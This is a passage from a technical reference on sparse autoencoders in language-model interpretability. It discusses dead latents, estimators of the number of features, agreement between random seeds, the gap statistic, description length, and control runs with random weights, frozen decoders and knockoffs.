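The OpenAI team found up to 90 per cent dead latents in runs without countermeasures, but with countermeasures only 7 per cent were dead in its SAE with 16 million latents. The lower figure shows that the countermeasures keep latents in use, not that GPT-4's activations need about 15 million features. Starting each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction also reduced the number of dead latents, so switching off the auxiliary loss alone may not restore dead latents as a sign that the dictionary is too large. The cluster test should include runs without either measure.

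### Training with added noise

Training with noise can also make an autoencoder sparser. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders with one ReLU layer on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. They added Gaussian noise to each input and trained the network to reconstruct the clean version, with no L1 penalty. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, adding more noise reduced the number of units active on each input, up to a limit.

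A unit passes some of the noise to the output only when it is active. The target no longer contains the noise, so copying it raises the loss. Training therefore lowers each unit's constant until only a strong input activates the unit, so the noise discourages false positives here, although it encouraged them in the cluster example.

In practice, nobody has a clean version of a language model's activations. An experimenter can add further noise, but the target will still contain the noise that was already there. If the original noise has variance σ² per dimension and the added noise has variance τ², the amount by which a noise latent can lower the error shrinks to a share

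σ² / (σ² + τ²)

of its previous value. With equal amounts of noise, the 500 surplus latents in the cluster test would improve explained variance by about 1 percentage point instead of 2. The added noise weakens the incentive to fit noise, but only a penalty or a threshold can outweigh it.

All 10,000 units in the network trained on CIFAR-10 stayed live, although there is no evidence that the images contain 10,000 features. The researchers considered the lack of dead units an advantage over L1 penalties, but it is a drawback for a false-positive test. The Conjecture researchers' denoising autoencoders are a better guide to feature recovery because their toy data had known features, but those data had no noise of their own. A useful next experiment would be to train denoising autoencoders on the twelve clusters, with noise both in the data and added to the input, and count the live units that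 match no centre.

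## Estimating the number of features when the answer is hidden

Any estimate of the number of features in a language model has to come from the trained SAEs or from a comparison with data that have no features.

### The three estimators of 2022

The Conjecture researchers looked for indicators of the right dictionary size that didn't require knowing the true features. They trained SAEs on their toy data with many combinations of dictionary size and L1 coefficient, then checked whether each indicator identified the settings they knew to be right, 512 latents and an L1 coefficient between 0.03 and 0.3.

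**Dead latents.** If surplus latents die, the appearance of dead latents shows that the dictionary has become too large. The team counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in the last 500 training batches (128,000 samples). Dead latents almost never appeared in dictionaries of 512 latents or fewer. In larger dictionaries, they appeared as the dictionary size or the penalty increased. The largest dictionary and heaviest penalty without dead latents were 512 latents and a coefficient of 0.177, well inside the right range.

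As the L1 coefficient rises, the reconstruction error stays roughly constant for a while and then jumps. The L1 term also levels off before it falls to zero. In the range where both were flat, the latents matched the true features. To find the dictionary size as well, the team put the logarithms of both terms on a common scale and added them. The sum should peak at the right L1 coefficient, unless the dictionary is so small that any sparsity harms reconstruction. A reader criticized the resulting plot, and a team member agreed that it was probably better to look at each term separately.

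**Agreement between sizes.** The team reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. They calculated MMCS between two dictionaries, with the smaller one in place of the true features, and considered four cases:

- If both have the right size, both learn the true features and agree closely.
- If one is too small, it learns mixtures or only the commonest features, and agreement is lower.
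- If the smaller one is right and the other too large, agreement stays high, because MMCS ignores the surplus latents of the larger dictionary.
- If both are too large, the surplus latents of the smaller one also need partners. They find only poor ones, so agreement falls.

Agreement between each dictionary and all larger ones should therefore peak at the true number of features, as it did on the toy data. The fourth case assumes that surplus latents differ from one dictionary to the next, which isn't true of all false positives.

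*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) repeated the toy experiments and published code for them.

### What happened on a language model

The team then applied the estimators to a language model with 31 million parameters and six layers. They trained SAEs on its MLP activations, the outputs of the 1,024 neurons inside a layer, and mainly reported the second layer. The results did not settle on a number:

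- No latents died, even in the largest dictionary, which had 102,400.
- The combined loss dropped sharply at about 1,024 latents but had no obvious peak.
- Agreement between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4. It was slightly higher along a faint ridge, which might have continued beyond 102,400 latents.

The researchers found no dead latents, which they called very weak, tentative evidence of more than 100,000 features. They calculated that this was over 400 features for each of the 256 dimensions of the model's residual stream, which carries information between layers. The ratio would be 100 features per neuron, since the model has 1,024 neurons.

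The researchers thought the model could have many real features, because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions and the model's vocabulary alone had 50,304 tokens. A reader had suggested a baseline guess of about 50,000 features in layer 0, the first layer, based on the vocabulary size. The true number could be higher, because the MLP in layer 0 follows an attention step that can combine tokens from different positions, or lower, because a small network may compress some directions away.

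The uncertainty in both directions is too large to use layer 0 to calibrate the estimators. The embeddings before any attention would be a better baseline. Each one is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so one direction per token and one per position are enough to describe them all. An estimate of 100,000 features there would almost certainly be wrong.

The researchers also listed irreducible noise as a possible reason for the missing dead latents, and read the low agreement as a sign of noisier data. The agreement of 0.4 is poor evidence of shared features, even though it is above the 0.14 that random directions would reach in 1,024 dimensions with 102,400 latents (calculated for this reference). The activations were mostly positive, and even random directions have high cosine similarity with one another if all their entries are positive.

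In an April 2023 follow-up, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, the team suspected that severe undertraining had caused the earlier mismatch. They had trained SAEs on a much smaller model, with 64 neurons per MLP layer, and the plots looked much more like those for toy data. They "very, very tentatively" put the number of features between 512 and 1,024. After labelling a subset, they estimated that about 600 were easy to label. The follow-up supports the undertraining explanation, but it doesn't rule out the others because the model had changed too.

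The code also averaged the penalty over the latents, which made dead latents less likely. At the same published coefficient, each activation was penalized 100 times less in a dictionary of 102,400 latents than in one of 1,024 (calculated for this reference), so the penalty did little to make surplus latents die. Lee Sharkey, one of the authors, later called the averaging "pretty silly". He also regretted publishing a specific number of features, because many people had read too much into it despite the caveats.

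A dictionary can also be mostly useless without containing any dead latents. In Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), none of the 16,384 latents were dead, but about 60 per cent were in the rarely firing group described earlier. He could not interpret them, and removing them lowered the SAE's performance only from 92 to 91 per cent. A commenter suggested that these latents were still dying. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so it dies more slowly as it fires less often. Together, these points leave almost no support for the figure of 100,000, though they don't show that the true number is smaller.

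### What the estimators would report on data with few features

The table shows what each estimator should report on three datasets from the minimum set. These are predictions made for this reference, not experimental results. The clusters are the twelve well-separated ones in 256 dimensions, and n is the number of dimensions.

| Estimator | Twelve clusters | Square | Isotropic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
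| Dead latents | 12 with a heavy penalty, otherwise every latent | Every latent with TopK and k = 1, unclear with L1 | Every latent, or none with a heavy penalty |
| Flat regions in the loss | 12 with a heavy penalty, 2n with a light one | 4 | 2n |
| Agreement between sizes | 12, or no peak if the clusters split | The largest size tried | No peak, agreement at chance |

The estimator based on dead latents is the most likely to overcount features by a wide margin. With λ = 7 on the cluster data, each surplus latent would fire about 27 times in the team's window of 128,000 samples, so the estimator would count all of them as features. A λ of about 10 would keep most of them from firing in that window, but a researcher who didn't know the noise level would have no reason to choose it.

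Flat regions are misleading for a different reason. A penalty that is small compared with the activations hardly changes either term, whatever the data. An SAE with 2n latents can copy any n-dimensional input, so noise also produces a flat region once the dictionary reaches that size. If the inputs are mostly positive, n latents are nearly enough. The sharp drop at 1,024 latents in the language-model run may therefore reflect the number of neurons in the layer, which is also 1,024, rather than the number of features.

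Agreement between dictionaries of different sizes works well on noise, where it stays near chance (about 0.2). It fails when false positives resemble one another. If 512 latents are divided among the twelve clusters, each latent has a cosine of about 0.98 with others from its cluster, whether in its own dictionary or another, so agreement stays high as the dictionary grows. In a square, agreement rises with dictionary size because the latents crowd together. With sixteen evenly spaced latents, every direction already has a cosine of at least 0.98 with the nearest one.

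### Agreement between random seeds

Researchers can also train several SAEs of the same size from different random seeds and see which latents recur.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) pairs the latents of two SAEs by one-to-one matching, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. It counts a latent as shared if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. On the larger model Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

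Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automatic explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with the matched latent in another run was only about 0.10.

The overlap between two SAE runs doesn't give the total number of features, because SAEs find some latents nearly every time and others hardly ever. If each SAE found a random 32,768 features from a fixed pool, we could estimate the total as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice, and an overlap of 42 per cent would imply a pool of about 78,000. But then only 1.3 per cent of latents should be unique to one SAE after nine runs, and the actual figure was 35 per cent. The nine SAEs also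 contained over 100,000 distinct latents between them, more than the supposed pool (all calculated for this reference).

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this pattern directly in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and recording how often each latent of one run reappeared in the others. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Removing unstable latents barely affected reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of stable ones.

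Agreement between SAEs also depends strongly on the settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs for each value of k on a model with 512 dimensions. The share of latents that recurred in all three was 64 per cent at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and 3 per cent at k = 256. A count of recurring latents would thus fall from about 5,300 to 280 if the researcher raised k from 64 to 256.

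*Position* reports a more optimistic result, an MCC of about 0.80 between seeds for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. MCC is an average cosine, whereas the 42 per cent is a share of matched latents, so the two figures don't directly conflict. The dictionaries in *Position* were also half the size, and its result comes from the settings that gave the highest agreement. Its TopK SAEs agreed better than its L1 ones, but Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. *Position* notes that many latents in its L1 SAEs were rarely active, which lowered their average.

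### Why agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary

False positives can recur as reliably as true features. Almost every SAE in the 2024 experiment learned the diagonals of a square, for example. The average encoder direction of Nanda's rare latents was also almost the same in two runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. The commenter suggested that dying latents all turn towards whichever direction makes them fire least. That direction depends on the data, so it can recur without representing a feature.

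Memorised samples can also recur across seeds. Two SAEs with 1,000 latents each will agree perfectly if both store the same 1,000 noise points. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every seed the same data in the same order. Memorisation is unlikely on datasets as large as theirs, but Lim and colleagues note that the shared order probably makes seeds easier to match. On a small dataset, each seed should get its own samples.

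Lim and colleagues also tested whether latents matched only because the dictionary was crowded. They randomly rotated one dictionary, which preserves the angles between its latents but destroys real correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no match exceeded 0.7. They also compared when the latents fired. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while a latent and its second-best match were almost uncorrelated. This comparison would help with split clusters, whose latents point in similar directions but fire on different samples.

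True features can also fail to recur across seeds. In the *Position* test with 160 latents for 80 features, agreement between seeds was only 0.77, although recovery was 0.95. With only 80 latents for 800 features, agreement was 0.75 and recovery was 0.60. On Pythia-160M, the rarest latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent, so a test based on agreement tends to miss rare features.

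Gerasimov and colleagues built data in which geometry, rather than frequency, made some features hard to reproduce. They placed 80 features in general directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run. The SAEs also found roughly the right plane, but the 20 features in it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many sets of directions within a plane describe the data about equally well. Agreement between runs therefore measures how reproducible a latent is, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse it, but the number of reproducible latents can be higher or lower than the number of features.

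### The gap statistic

Cluster analysis has a similar problem. Adding clusters always improves the fit, so the fit alone can't show how many there are. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the improvement with what featureless data would give. Let W_k be the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their clusters when there are k clusters. The procedure has four steps:

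1. Cluster the data with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and record W_k each time.
2. Generate several reference datasets with no clusters, and cluster them in the same way.
3. Calculate Gap(k) = (average log W_k on the reference data) − (log W_k on the real data).
4. Choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s, where s is the standard error of Gap(k + 1).

For the twelve well-separated clusters, the reference data is Gaussian noise with the same overall covariance. The gap is 0 at k = 1, 0.15 at 6, 0.44 at 11 and 0.51 at 12. It then falls slowly, because further clusters improve the fit to the reference data more than the fit to the real data, and the method returns 12. On pure noise the gap stays at about 0 and the method returns 1, meaning no division into clusters (calculated for this report).

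The gap statistic's estimate depends on the reference distribution used to represent featureless data. *Uncovering the formation of ultra-compact dwarf galaxies by multivariate statistical analysis* (2012) describes two common choices, points spread evenly over the range of each variable or over a box aligned with the principal components. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) reports that other researchers had found that the method tends to overestimate the number of clusters, and that some had recommended a normal distribution as the reference. For a filled square, an even spread over the same range gives the right answer, a single cluster. A Gaussian reference gives a gap of about 0.37 at k = 4, and the gap keeps growing towards 0.74 as k rises (also calculated for this report), so the method would report many clusters instead of one.

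For SAEs, the test error of a dictionary with m latents can replace W_k. The OpenAI measurements described earlier, which compared GPT-2 activations with Gaussian noise, suggest that the gap would grow by about 0.15 with every doubling of the dictionary and have no peak within the range tested. This is good evidence that the activations have structure the noise lacks, but it doesn't give the number of features.

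### Description length

Another approach treats an SAE as a way of compressing data. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count the bits needed to send one input to someone who already has the decoder. The sender has to name the active latents and give their activations, which takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ m)

bits, where B is the number of bits per activation. The best SAE is the one with the shortest description at a given reconstruction error. A larger dictionary may need fewer active latents, but naming each one takes more bits.

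For a published GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and B = 7, the description takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original activations takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens takes 13,993 bits according to Ayonrinde and colleagues, but this figure seems to multiply B by log₂ m where their formula adds them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE's 1,405.

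One test of the description-length criterion used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and compared SAEs that all had the same test error. Very wide and sparse SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while narrow and dense ones learned small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes.

Description length also limits latents that merge features. Suppose two features are each present on 5 per cent of samples. Adding a third latent for the combination always lowers L0. If the features are independent, however, it raises the number of bits needed to specify which latents are on from 0.573 to 0.577 per sample. If they occur together on 4 per cent of samples, it lowers the number to 0.40 (calculated for this reference from the formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues). The merged latent is then worth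 having, whether or not the experimenter used it to generate the data.

On the twelve clusters, larger dictionaries also leave a slightly smaller error, so a fair comparison has to include the bits needed to send that error. Splitting the clusters among 512 latents takes about 5 more bits per sample to send the latents and about 4 fewer to send the error. Using a second active latent to fit noise adds 21 bits and removes 7, so twelve latents give the shorter description. For data in a square, four latents need 18 bits, but sending the two coordinates with a sign each takes only 16, so the criterion correctly rules out a sparse dictionary (all figures calculated for this reference).

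Of the methods in this section, description length works best on these simple datasets, because choosing among many noise directions takes at least as many bits as it saves. On a language model, the dictionary size it selects still depends on how much error the researcher accepts and how precisely the activations are sent. The method finds the dictionary that gives the shortest description under those choices, which may have more or fewer latents than the model has features.

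## Control runs on language model activations

Researchers can't count false positives directly on a language model's activations. As with the noise and cluster datasets, though, they can run the whole pipeline on something that can't contain learned features and compare its scores with the real model's. If the control scores as well as the real model, the score isn't evidence of learned features. Researchers have built such controls by replacing the model's weights, its inputs, parts of the SAE, or the latents' activations with random numbers.

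### Random weights and random inputs

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model itself. (The paper's earlier title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*.) They used Pythia, a public family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main SAEs were TopK with k = 32 and 64 latents per dimension, trained on 100 million tokens' worth of residual-stream activations. They compared five versions of each model:

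- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Re-randomised with embeddings:** every weight is a new Gaussian number, with the mean and variance of the trained weight matrix it belongs to.
- **Re-randomised without embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained token embeddings.
- **Step 0:** the model's own weights before any training.
- **Noise control:** the trained weights, but with fresh Gaussian noise in place of the embedding at every token, so the same word never gets the same vector twice.

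They then scored 100 random latents from each SAE for automatic interpretability. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from passages that activated it. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

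On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and randomised versions scored about the same, while the noise control was near chance. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained versions, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. In reconstruction, the randomised models were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control, which often had much lower explained variance.

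The noise control plays the same role here as pure noise in the toy tests. Its low score shows that the explaining model doesn't find a convincing pattern in just any set of passages. The randomised models' high scores therefore reflect something real in their activations that did not come from training.

Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on ten times as many tokens for two of the model sizes and got similar results. They repeated the measurements with five random seeds only on the smallest model. On the 1-billion-parameter model, they also trained SAEs with only 2 latents per dimension and k = 4. These reconstructed the activations much worse but had about the same interpretability scores. The score is therefore insensitive to large changes in the SAE as well as in the model.

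Dictionary size may explain part of the effect of model size, but is unlikely to explain all of it. With 64 latents per dimension, the smallest model's SAE has 32,768 latents and the largest model's has 262,144 (calculated for this reference). The vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAE has room for a latent per token. But when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary from about 12,000 to 98,000 latents on the 160-million-parameter model, the five versions kept the same order.

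### What the latents of a random model respond to

Many latents in the randomised models respond to a single token. One latent in a model with random weights and embeddings fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explaining model generated the explanation that it responds to people or entities with authority over something. An explanation can therefore make a single-token latent sound abstract.

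Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation over the different tokens in its top examples. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't show this rise. In the noise control, it was high throughout because no token had a consistent vector.

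The most useful comparison combines entropy with interpretability. In the randomised models, latents that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor explanations, whereas some such latents in the trained model had good ones. Averaging over all latents hides this difference. Entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction, because a latent that fires on random tokens also has high entropy.

### Why a random network can look sparse

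Heap and colleagues suggest that their result may arise because the text already has sparse structure that a random network preserves, or because the network adds sparse structure of its own.

A single random layer without a ReLU does preserve it. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are feature directions and z holds their sparse strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

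Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The same sparse strengths now multiply a new set of directions, WD. An SAE could in principle find these directions even though W was not learned.

To test networks with a ReLU, the researchers generated toy data with the 2022 recipe. They passed the data through an untrained two-layer network and trained L1 SAEs on both the network's inputs and outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian data of equal mean and standard deviation.

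On the inputs, the SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly after 100 passes over only 9,000 training samples. At any given explained variance, they also needed much less activation on the toy data than on the Gaussian data. This difference was small on the untrained network's outputs, because even Gaussian inputs produced outputs that looked fairly sparse. The network had therefore added sparse structure that didn't come from features in the input. Word vectors and Pythia's token embeddings also looked sparser after passing through such a network.

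Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more for language models. They also point out that preserving or amplifying sparse structure is a simple computation, which an SAE may be describing correctly. The "Stark" latent is therefore a false positive if it is taken as evidence of something the model learned, but not if it is taken only as a feature of the text.

### The contrast with the 2023 result

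In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control on a one-layer model and reached a more favourable conclusion. They shuffled the entries of each trained weight matrix and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many latents fired on single tokens, such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on parts of LaTeX or computer code in ways the researchers could not make sense of. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the tokens alone provide.

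According to Heap and colleagues, automatic interpretability scores also separated the trained and random one-layer models well. They connect this with their finding that the gap is wider in small models. The two studies also examined different activations, with Bricken and colleagues using the neurons of an MLP layer and Heap and colleagues using the residual stream. The residual stream carries each token's embedding forward through the network, so single-token latents should be easier to find there, even in a random model.

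Both studies found mainly single-token latents in random models and more complex ones in trained models, but their conclusions differ on whether an average score can detect this difference.

Bricken and colleagues also checked how latents affect the model's output, which is not used to train the SAE. Switching off a latent for Arabic script made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding the latent at a high value made the model generate Arabic text. In a model with shuffled weights, later layers have not learned to use any direction in this way. A latent that passes this check is connected to something the model uses, but a blend of several features could also pass. The latents analysed in most detail were chosen because they were easy to test.

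### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic tests appeared earlier, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Most of their results come from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latent directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
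- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

In the first of the three main tests, which measures interpretability, a language model predicts from a latent's description whether a passage activates it, and the score is the share of correct predictions. In the second, probing, a classifier has to detect a concept, such as a positive review, from the single latent that best separates the examples. In the third, editing, the researchers try to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, by changing latents, without altering other facts about Paris. The editing score averages success at changing the one fact and preserving the others.

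In the headline results, the baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single baseline achieved all three baseline scores. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
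| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing but falls far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. The frozen decoder also reconstructs activations less accurately. With JumpReLU, it explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE.

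The word "match" in the paper's abstract is too strong. Across 30 comparisons on two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines at reconstruction in all 30, at one-latent probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three seeds per setting, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that trained SAEs and the baselines perform equally well. The baselines do show that a probing accuracy of 0.69 can occur without any learned directions.

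### How random the baselines are

The frozen decoder's reconstruction is close to the level expected by chance. The earlier formula for random dictionaries gives an explained variance of 0.41 for the Gemma SAEs and 0.30 for a larger set trained on Llama 3 8B (calculated for this reference). The measured values were 0.43 and 0.27 with uniformly random directions and BatchTopK. The 0.57 in the table comes from directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations, so that baseline already contains some information about the model.

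The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still turn by 37 degrees. That is enough to gain a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting value, compared with about 0.10 by chance for a dictionary of this size (both calculated for this reference). Korznikov and colleagues prove that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction. Close matches are therefore extremely unlikely, but partial matches remain possible and might be enough for a good editing score.

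Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, explained variance was 0.69, probing accuracy 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. This small movement provides about 60 per cent of the improvement in reconstruction that full training gives over a completely frozen decoder with the same starting directions (calculated for this reference). They take this as a sign that SAEs can reach good scores through small adjustments to random directions. But the adjustments might also be where the SAE stores what it has learned. Removing the starting component from each direction and scoring only what remains would help to distinguish these two explanations.

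The editing test provides a useful comparison only on the middle layer of Gemma, where trained SAEs scored 0.72. On Llama and on a later layer of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it fails to change the target fact but leaves all the others intact. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama scored 0.485 on editing even though it explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was at chance (0.50). Similar editing scores on those layers are therefore weak evidence about the baselines.

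Latents can also be interpretable without learned activation patterns. About 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. A latent with a random encoder direction and a high threshold fires only on inputs that lie far along that direction, and those inputs may well share a topic or a word, even though training the SAE did not find that similarity.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design, with the same data and settings, and comparing each score separately. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

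### Knockoffs and the false discovery rate

The controls so far compare average scores. A researcher may instead want to know which latents are related to a label, such as whether a film review is positive. Even if none of 32,768 latents were related to the label, a test with a 5 per cent false positive rate would pick out about 1,600 by chance.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's activations that keeps their correlations with the other latents but has no link of its own to the label. The procedure, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an SAE for the smallest Pythia model, was as follows:

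1. Keep the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768.
2. Generate a knockoff for each one from the means and covariances of the latents, without using the labels.
3. Train a single classifier on all 1,024 columns, with an L1 penalty on its weights.
4. For each latent, calculate W, the absolute weight of the latent minus the absolute weight of its knockoff.
5. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1.
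6. Select the latents with W ≥ t.

If a latent has no link to the label, it is no more useful to the classifier than its knockoff, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many are above t by chance. Under the method's assumptions, this keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of selections that are false, at or below 10 per cent.

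Enkhbayar obtained a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 of the 512 latents. A ratio of at most 0.1 means that no more than 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or less (calculated for this reference).

This method counts a latent as "false" if it gives the classifier no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide. A latent for French text would be false in a test on English film reviews, and two identical sentiment latents would both be false because neither adds information to the other. Enkhbayar's claim that the 383 excluded latents represent noise or spurious correlations therefore doesn't follow. Some may respond to other subjects, and others may be linked to sentiment too weakly to pass the threshold.

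Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative W as misleading. But chance would produce a few strongly negative values, because the method relies on unrelated latents having negative values as often as positive ones. As further evidence, Enkhbayar reports that the average W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest. Selecting latents by W guarantees some separation, and the top quarter of pure Gaussian noise would give a ratio of about 2 (calculated for this reference).

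The 10 per cent guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions, so the share of false selections among these 129 could be higher. It also assumes that each latent and its knockoff are statistically interchangeable. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, which produces negative values and almost never an exact zero. Real latent activations are never negative, and one of the highest-ranked latents was zero on about 95 per cent of inputs. The study covered one task, one layer and one random seed, and reported the classifier's accuracy only on its training data, where it was 77 per cent.

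A simple check would be to shuffle the labels and rerun the procedure on the same latents. Any selection would then be a false positive, so a working method should usually select nothing.

### Which benchmark scores track true quality

Comparing a trained SAE with a control is useful only if the score measures a desirable property. In May 2026, Chanin checked whether three SAEBench tests do this by recreating them on synthetic data. He ranked 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench data by their scores on each test, then compared each ranking with the ranking by MCC, which measures how well the latents match the true features.

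A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. The tests use different numbers of latents, so the table gives the correlation at the lowest and highest numbers for which Chanin reported detailed results. "Missing features" are rare ones that the SAE had too few latents to represent, and a good benchmark should show no correlation for them.

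| Benchmark | Latents used | Fewest latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 1 and 16 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Probing, combinations that include a missing feature | 1 and 16 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Probing, missing features only | 1 and 16 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | 10 and 500 | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, missing features | 10 and 500 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
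| Spurious Correlation Removal | 10 and 500 | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Probing follows true quality reasonably well, but its main weakness is that it reaches its ceiling too early. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Targeted Probe Perturbation switches off the latents that matter most for detecting one class and checks whether detection of related classes stays intact. At its usual setting of 10 latents, the score was unrelated to MCC. It also tracked MCC better on features that the SAEs had no room for than on those they could represent. Spurious Correlation Removal, on which a perfect dictionary scored below many trained ones, ranked better SAEs lower when it used 500 latents. On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training at that setting. Chanin advises against using either test.

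He could not check automatic interpretability or editing this way, because both need real text or a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAE on those two tests. It is therefore unknown whether the scores measure feature quality poorly or the soft-frozen decoder had learned something useful.

The two studies can both be right about probing. Among Chanin's SAEs, those with better features tended to score higher, but this correlation doesn't mean that a high score requires learned features. With 73,728 random directions to choose from, one will separate positive from negative reviews fairly well if the activations contain that information.

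Measurement noise also makes small differences hard to interpret. In Chanin's repeated evaluations of one SAE, two single-run scores had to differ by 0.035 on one-latent probing and by 0.016 on interpretability before the difference was reliable. The 0.03 probing gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE is about the size that evaluation noise alone could produce in single runs. On a newer version of the probing test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, a difference of 0.004 is reliable, so repeating the frozen-baseline comparison there would give a much clearer answer.

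### Which false positives each control can detect

| Control | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Scores that come from the text or the network's architecture, without training | Latents that mix several learned features |
| Noise embeddings | A scoring method that gives high scores to anything | Latents that reflect regularities in real text |
| Frozen decoder or encoder | Scores that a large random dictionary can reach | Learned latents that fit the data but match no true feature |
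| Knockoffs | Links between a latent and a label that arose by chance in the sample | False features that do predict the label |

None of these controls replaces a test on new data for finding sample-specific false positives. An SAE can memorise samples from a random model as easily as from a trained one. Knockoffs address chance associations in a particular sample, but only those between latents and labels, so a memorised latent could still pass if it contained enough real signal to predict the label.

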